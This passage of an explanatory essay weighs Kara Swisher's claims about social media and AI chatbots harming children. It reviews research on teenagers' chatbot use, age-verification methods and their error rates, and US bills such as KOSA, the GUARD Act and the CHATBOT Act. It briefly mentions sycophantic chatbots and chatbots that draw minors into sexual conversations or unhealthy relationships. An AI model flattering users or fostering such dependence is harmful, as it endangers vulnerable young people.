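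Swisher called the sums a parking ticket but thought the verdicts mattered because juries had done what federal regulators had not. She told Zuckerberg to "just pay the money and fix it". Turning to AI, she said that on the day of the Los Angeles verdict, Donald Trump had named Zuckerberg and other technology executives to a council advising on AI policy, and that it included no critics of the industry. "They have shown no ability to control themselves," she told listeners, adding that people needed to stop them now.

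She was less clear about what the executives had known. She said there was "all kinds of evidence that they know it", but moments later she said that cigarette makers had understood nicotine, whereas technology executives think nothing is ever their fault. Her comparison of Character.AI's makers to drug dealers works only if the makers knew.

Galloway said the companies would argue that social media helps with homework, connects the parents of children with rare diseases and does more good than harm overall. He agreed, but pointed out that fossil fuels also do more good than harm and still have emission limits.

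The verdict is good evidence about the conduct of two companies and the injury to one woman. It cannot settle Swisher's claim that social media has damaged a generation, on which researchers still disagree. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 young people in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

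Swisher sides with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* she calls "critically important". Haidt objects that such studies combine social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys, which hides a larger effect on girls who use social media heavily. His objection to averaging is reasonable, but most of the evidence on heavy users is also correlational, and girls may spend more time online because they are unhappy.

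Even if Haidt is right about social media, his conclusion may not apply to chatbots. He attributes part of social media's harm to constant comparison with other people, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no audience and no bullies. It also has no classmate who might notice a worrying message and tell someone. These dangers are different enough that researchers have to study chatbots directly.

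### Studies of chatbots and young people

*I am here for you* (2025), by Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang, is one of the more useful tests of Swisher's claim about lonely children. The researchers recruited 284 children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They all read two conversations in which a chatbot answered a child's everyday social problem. In one it wrote like a friend and promised to be there, and in the other it made clear that it was not human and gave plainer information. The children more often preferred the friendly version, which they found more trustworthy though no more helpful. Those who preferred it also had more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than the other children. This is what Swisher would predict about who is attracted to companion chatbots. But the children only read conversations, so the study cannot show whether using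 such a chatbot would have made them lonelier.

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, a third of teenagers who used AI companions had discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person. But companions had not replaced other people for most of these teenagers. Eighty percent spent more time with real friends than with companions, and 39% said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion.

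Some young people also say chatbots help when they are distressed. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful. This is strong evidence that they were satisfied, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone got better, and users would also rate a sycophantic chatbot as helpful.

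The best experiment on chatbots and loneliness used adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, every day for four weeks. People who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. A similar experiment on lonely teenagers would be hard to justify ethically, so better evidence may be slow to arrive.

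McCloskey does not want to wait for it. She writes that with smartphones, social media and screens in schools, policymakers and companies "erred on the side of sorry rather than safe", and that the surest protection now is to limit children's access to AI completely. Her most specific figures concern schoolwork, not companionship. She cites a study of 27,000 students aged 12 to 18 in which those who used AI got better homework marks but scored 20% below their classmates in exams. If Swisher is right about the harm, more children could be hurt while policymakers wait. But limiting access completely would also take chatbots away from the young people in McBain's survey who said the advice had helped, some of whom may have had nobody else to ask.

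## Age limits, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act

Swisher has come closest to McCloskey's position when talking about social media. On *Pivot* on 12 December 2025, she backed Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which had taken effect two days earlier. She also backed Florida's law against accounts for children under 14, agreeing with the state's governor, Ron DeSantis, even though she called him an idiot. An appeals court had just let Florida enforce the law while a legal challenge continued.

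### What Swisher asks of companies and parents

In the Pivot episode *Disney's OpenAI Investment, Nvidia Chip Deal, and Australia’s New Social Media Ban* (2025), Swisher is angriest with Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, who had been lobbying Congress that week. She calls it "really shameful" for him to put the burden on parents when companies make the products. She holds both device makers and platforms responsible.

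Cook's request was narrower than Swisher made it sound. According to Lauren Feiner of The Verge, he asked lawmakers to rely on parents to give a child's age when they create the child's account, rather than make app stores check documents. Meta would prefer that app stores do the checking. It lobbied for the App Store Accountability Act, according to a campaign group quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*. Fortune (2026) reported that a House committee passed the bill 26 to 23 in March 2026. Swisher's answer is that both companies are responsible, which at least keeps either from shifting the blame to the other.

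Swisher thinks parents bear some responsibility too, and said they should put their own phones down around their children and take more interest in what the children do online. She had monitored her own children's use, but found it very difficult because "the tools suck". She wanted warning labels, and was impatient with companies that called privacy an obstacle: "I don't care. Figure it out, you're smart people." The transcript does not label the speakers here, but the remarks are evidently hers because they reply to a long speech by Galloway. The Clinton Foundation does not say which way she changed her mind about phones for children, but her other remarks suggest she became stricter.

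Warning labels are the weakest of her proposals. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in August 2026, Alex Ambrose argues that most users ignore labels and many children do not understand them. ITIF is a think tank that technology companies help to fund, but the Garcia case supports this argument, because Character.AI already displayed a notice above its chats saying that everything the characters said was made up.

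All of Swisher's remarks that day were about social media and phones. She did not mention KOSA, the GUARD Act (a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors) or any such ban. A statement from her on KOSA is hard to find, though she may have taken a position in another of her many episodes. Galloway, not Swisher, called for an age limit on Character.AI, and Garcia asked senators to keep under-18s off chatbots.

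Her support for Australia's ban does not show what she would do about chatbots, because the best argument for the ban applies poorly to them. Galloway argued in the same episode that a parent who takes one 15-year-old off Snapchat cuts that child off from friends who are still there, so it takes a law to get the children to leave together. A child who gives up a companion chatbot does not lose touch with classmates, so one family can act alone. The argument for a legal ban on companions would instead have to be that parents don't know about the chatbot or can't control it.

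### How a company can find out a user's age

American services have mostly accepted whatever age users give. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts the data a service can collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. But Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that the law depends on what the company actually knows, so a ticked box is usually enough. Stricter ways of checking age need more data, and all of them can fail.

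| Method | What the company relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie to match | Some adults have no valid document, and a child may borrow one |
| Linked account | A credit card or other account that only adults can hold | Some adults have none, and a child may use a parent's |
| Signal from the phone | A birth date entered at set-up; apps receive only an age range | A parent may enter a false date, or the child may use another phone |
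| Face scan | A selfie, from which software estimates age | Errors of a few years are common |
| Age prediction | Behaviour, such as when the user is active | A new account offers little evidence, and people of 17 and 18 behave alike |

Document checks are the most reliable method for people who have documents. But 2.6 million Americans have no government identification, and many of the 34.5 million without an up-to-date document would also struggle to pass a check. These people are disproportionately young or people of colour.

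To predict users' ages, a company typically trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows. The model learns which patterns go with which ages, then estimates how likely it is that any other account belongs to a minor. According to ITIF, OpenAI's system considers signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day it is active. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can leave the teen version by taking a selfie.

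The company has to choose how sure the model must be before it treats a user as a minor. Suppose a service has 100 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its model correctly classifies 95% of each group. It would treat 500,000 minors as adults and 5 million adults as minors. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more minors, it must ask even more adults for a selfie or a document.

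Published error rates are scarce and easy to misread. ITIF cites a success rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces, but does not say what age the software was testing for. The cut-off matters because it is much easier to tell that a 16-year-old is under 25 than under 18, though a high cut-off sends many young adults for a second check. When the US standards agency NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average on a large set of visa photos. An error of that size makes the result close to useless for a 17-year-old, although it hardly matters for a nine-year-old.

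The privacy objection is stronger than Swisher allows. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that "there's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive." Collections of identity documents attract hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals.

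Still, engineers have solved part of the problem. With a zero-knowledge proof, a phone can use a digital identity document to show an app that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name, a birth date or anything else. Alexis Hancock, Mullin's colleague, would prefer this to other methods, but points out that no rules stop a company from combining the result with everything else it knows about the user. Preventing this requires a privacy law, which Swisher put near the top of her list in 2024.

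### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote KOSA with social media in mind. Its central provision is a duty of care. Under the text they introduced in 2025, a platform would have to use reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors when designing features such as endless scrolling and notifications. These harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The duty would apply only if the harm was foreseeable and the feature contributed to it. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, so the government could act even if no bereaved family had sued.

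That text might not have covered all the products in the lawsuits. It defined an online platform as a service that mainly provides a forum for users' posts. Instagram fits that definition, and Meta's AI characters inside it presumably do too, but ChatGPT does not. Senators would have had to widen the definition to apply KOSA's duty to every chatbot.

The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024, together with an update to COPPA, by 91 votes to 3. Ron Wyden, who voted against it, feared that officials could use it against "legal and essential information to teens", according to The Spokesman-Review. The House never voted on that version. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by March 2026 House Republicans had rewritten the bill at least three times, partly to protect it from legal challenges.

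On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA. Lawmakers had left out the duty of care after critics warned of censorship, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The package would require chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and would have the Federal Trade Commission publish advice on using chatbots responsibly. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

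The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). As of early December, KOSA still appears to be waiting for a full Senate vote. If the two chambers do not pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

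In June the White House offered to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). This could be a bad trade for children who use chatbots, because states have done more than Congress. California already requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. By August 2026 state legislators had proposed nearly 100 chatbot bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording in these bills that exempts some of their main products.

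### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

Two other Senate bills are about chatbots specifically. The GUARD Act, which the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced with Blumenthal in October 2025, would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, whatever their parents think. Brown (2026), in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread* ID checks, a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, sets out its main requirements:

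- Every user of an AI chatbot, adult or child, would need an account, and the company would have to verify the user's age.
- The chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.
- It could not present itself as a therapist, doctor or other licensed professional.
- A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot likely to draw minors into sexual conversations would face a penalty of $250,000 per offence.

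The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, although Ted Cruz and Alex Padilla said it needed changes. It does not appear to have gone further.

Which chatbots the bill would ban for minors depends largely on its definition of an AI companion, a system that gives human-like replies and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. Brown thinks this could include any chatbot with a friendly tone, and so deprive teenagers of tutoring and language practice. Hawley correctly told Cruz that the bill would not ban all chatbots for minors. But OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. If that argument succeeded, the ban would not cover ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used. Congress could fix this by restricting what any chatbot may do with a minor instead of deciding which chatbots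 are companions.

The CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, leaves the decision to parents. According to ITIF, it would require family accounts for children under 13 and let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. It would also ban targeted advertising and order research into how chatbots affect children's social development. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it, with amendments, on the same day as KOSA, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It too appears to be waiting for the full Senate.

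The bill's weakness is that it relies on the kind of tools Swisher complained about. Parental controls help only families who set them up, and Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents failed even on linked accounts. ITIF worries about the logs of children's conversations that the bill would have companies keep, since some children ask a chatbot about their sexuality or health because they do not feel safe asking at home.

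### Free speech, access to help and evasion

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify age if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court accepted that the checks would burden adults to some extent. States could already keep pornography from children, but most conversations with an AI companion are not pornographic. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, ruling that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is forbidden to children.

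Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes age-check laws, told Transformer that the court sees children's speech rights as "tending to flow through parents". If he is right, the CHATBOT Act is more likely to survive a court challenge than the GUARD Act, which overrides parents. A law that regulates design may also be easier to defend than one that regulates content, but courts are still working that out in cases from California and Utah. No one yet knows how far a chatbot's replies count as speech, because the parties in Garcia settled before Judge Conway had to decide.

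The objection about access to help is harder to answer with a legal distinction. ITIF says more than 122 million Americans live where mental health professionals are scarce. A chatbot is available at night, when a parent or friend may not be. ITIF also fears that a vague duty of care would lead companies to block useful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid being sued. KOSA's supporters dispute this, and the 2025 text included a provision that platforms need not stop minors from searching for such material, but a cautious company might block it anyway.

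But a chatbot that is always available helps only if it is safe, and ITIF accepts in the same paper that some children have died or been badly hurt partly because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Garcia told senators that the technology was not safe for children "in its current form", which leaves room to let them use a better product later. A ban that exempted chatbots once they passed achievable safety tests would answer much of ITIF's objection.

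Opponents also say that children get around bans. Swisher expected this in Australia and did not mind: "That's what teens are there for." Blackburn compares online age limits with those for alcohol and strip clubs, which teenagers also evade but few people want to abolish. Transformer points out that the checks differ because a bouncer who looks at an identity card does not keep a copy.

Australia's first results show that a ban can at least make companies act. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts since the ban began. The country has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account. The total does not show how many opened new accounts or moved to other apps, or whether they were happier or slept better. Companion chatbots may be harder to police, because a teenager whom Character.AI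 turns away can try dozens of smaller apps, some with weaker safeguards and no age check beyond a box to tick.
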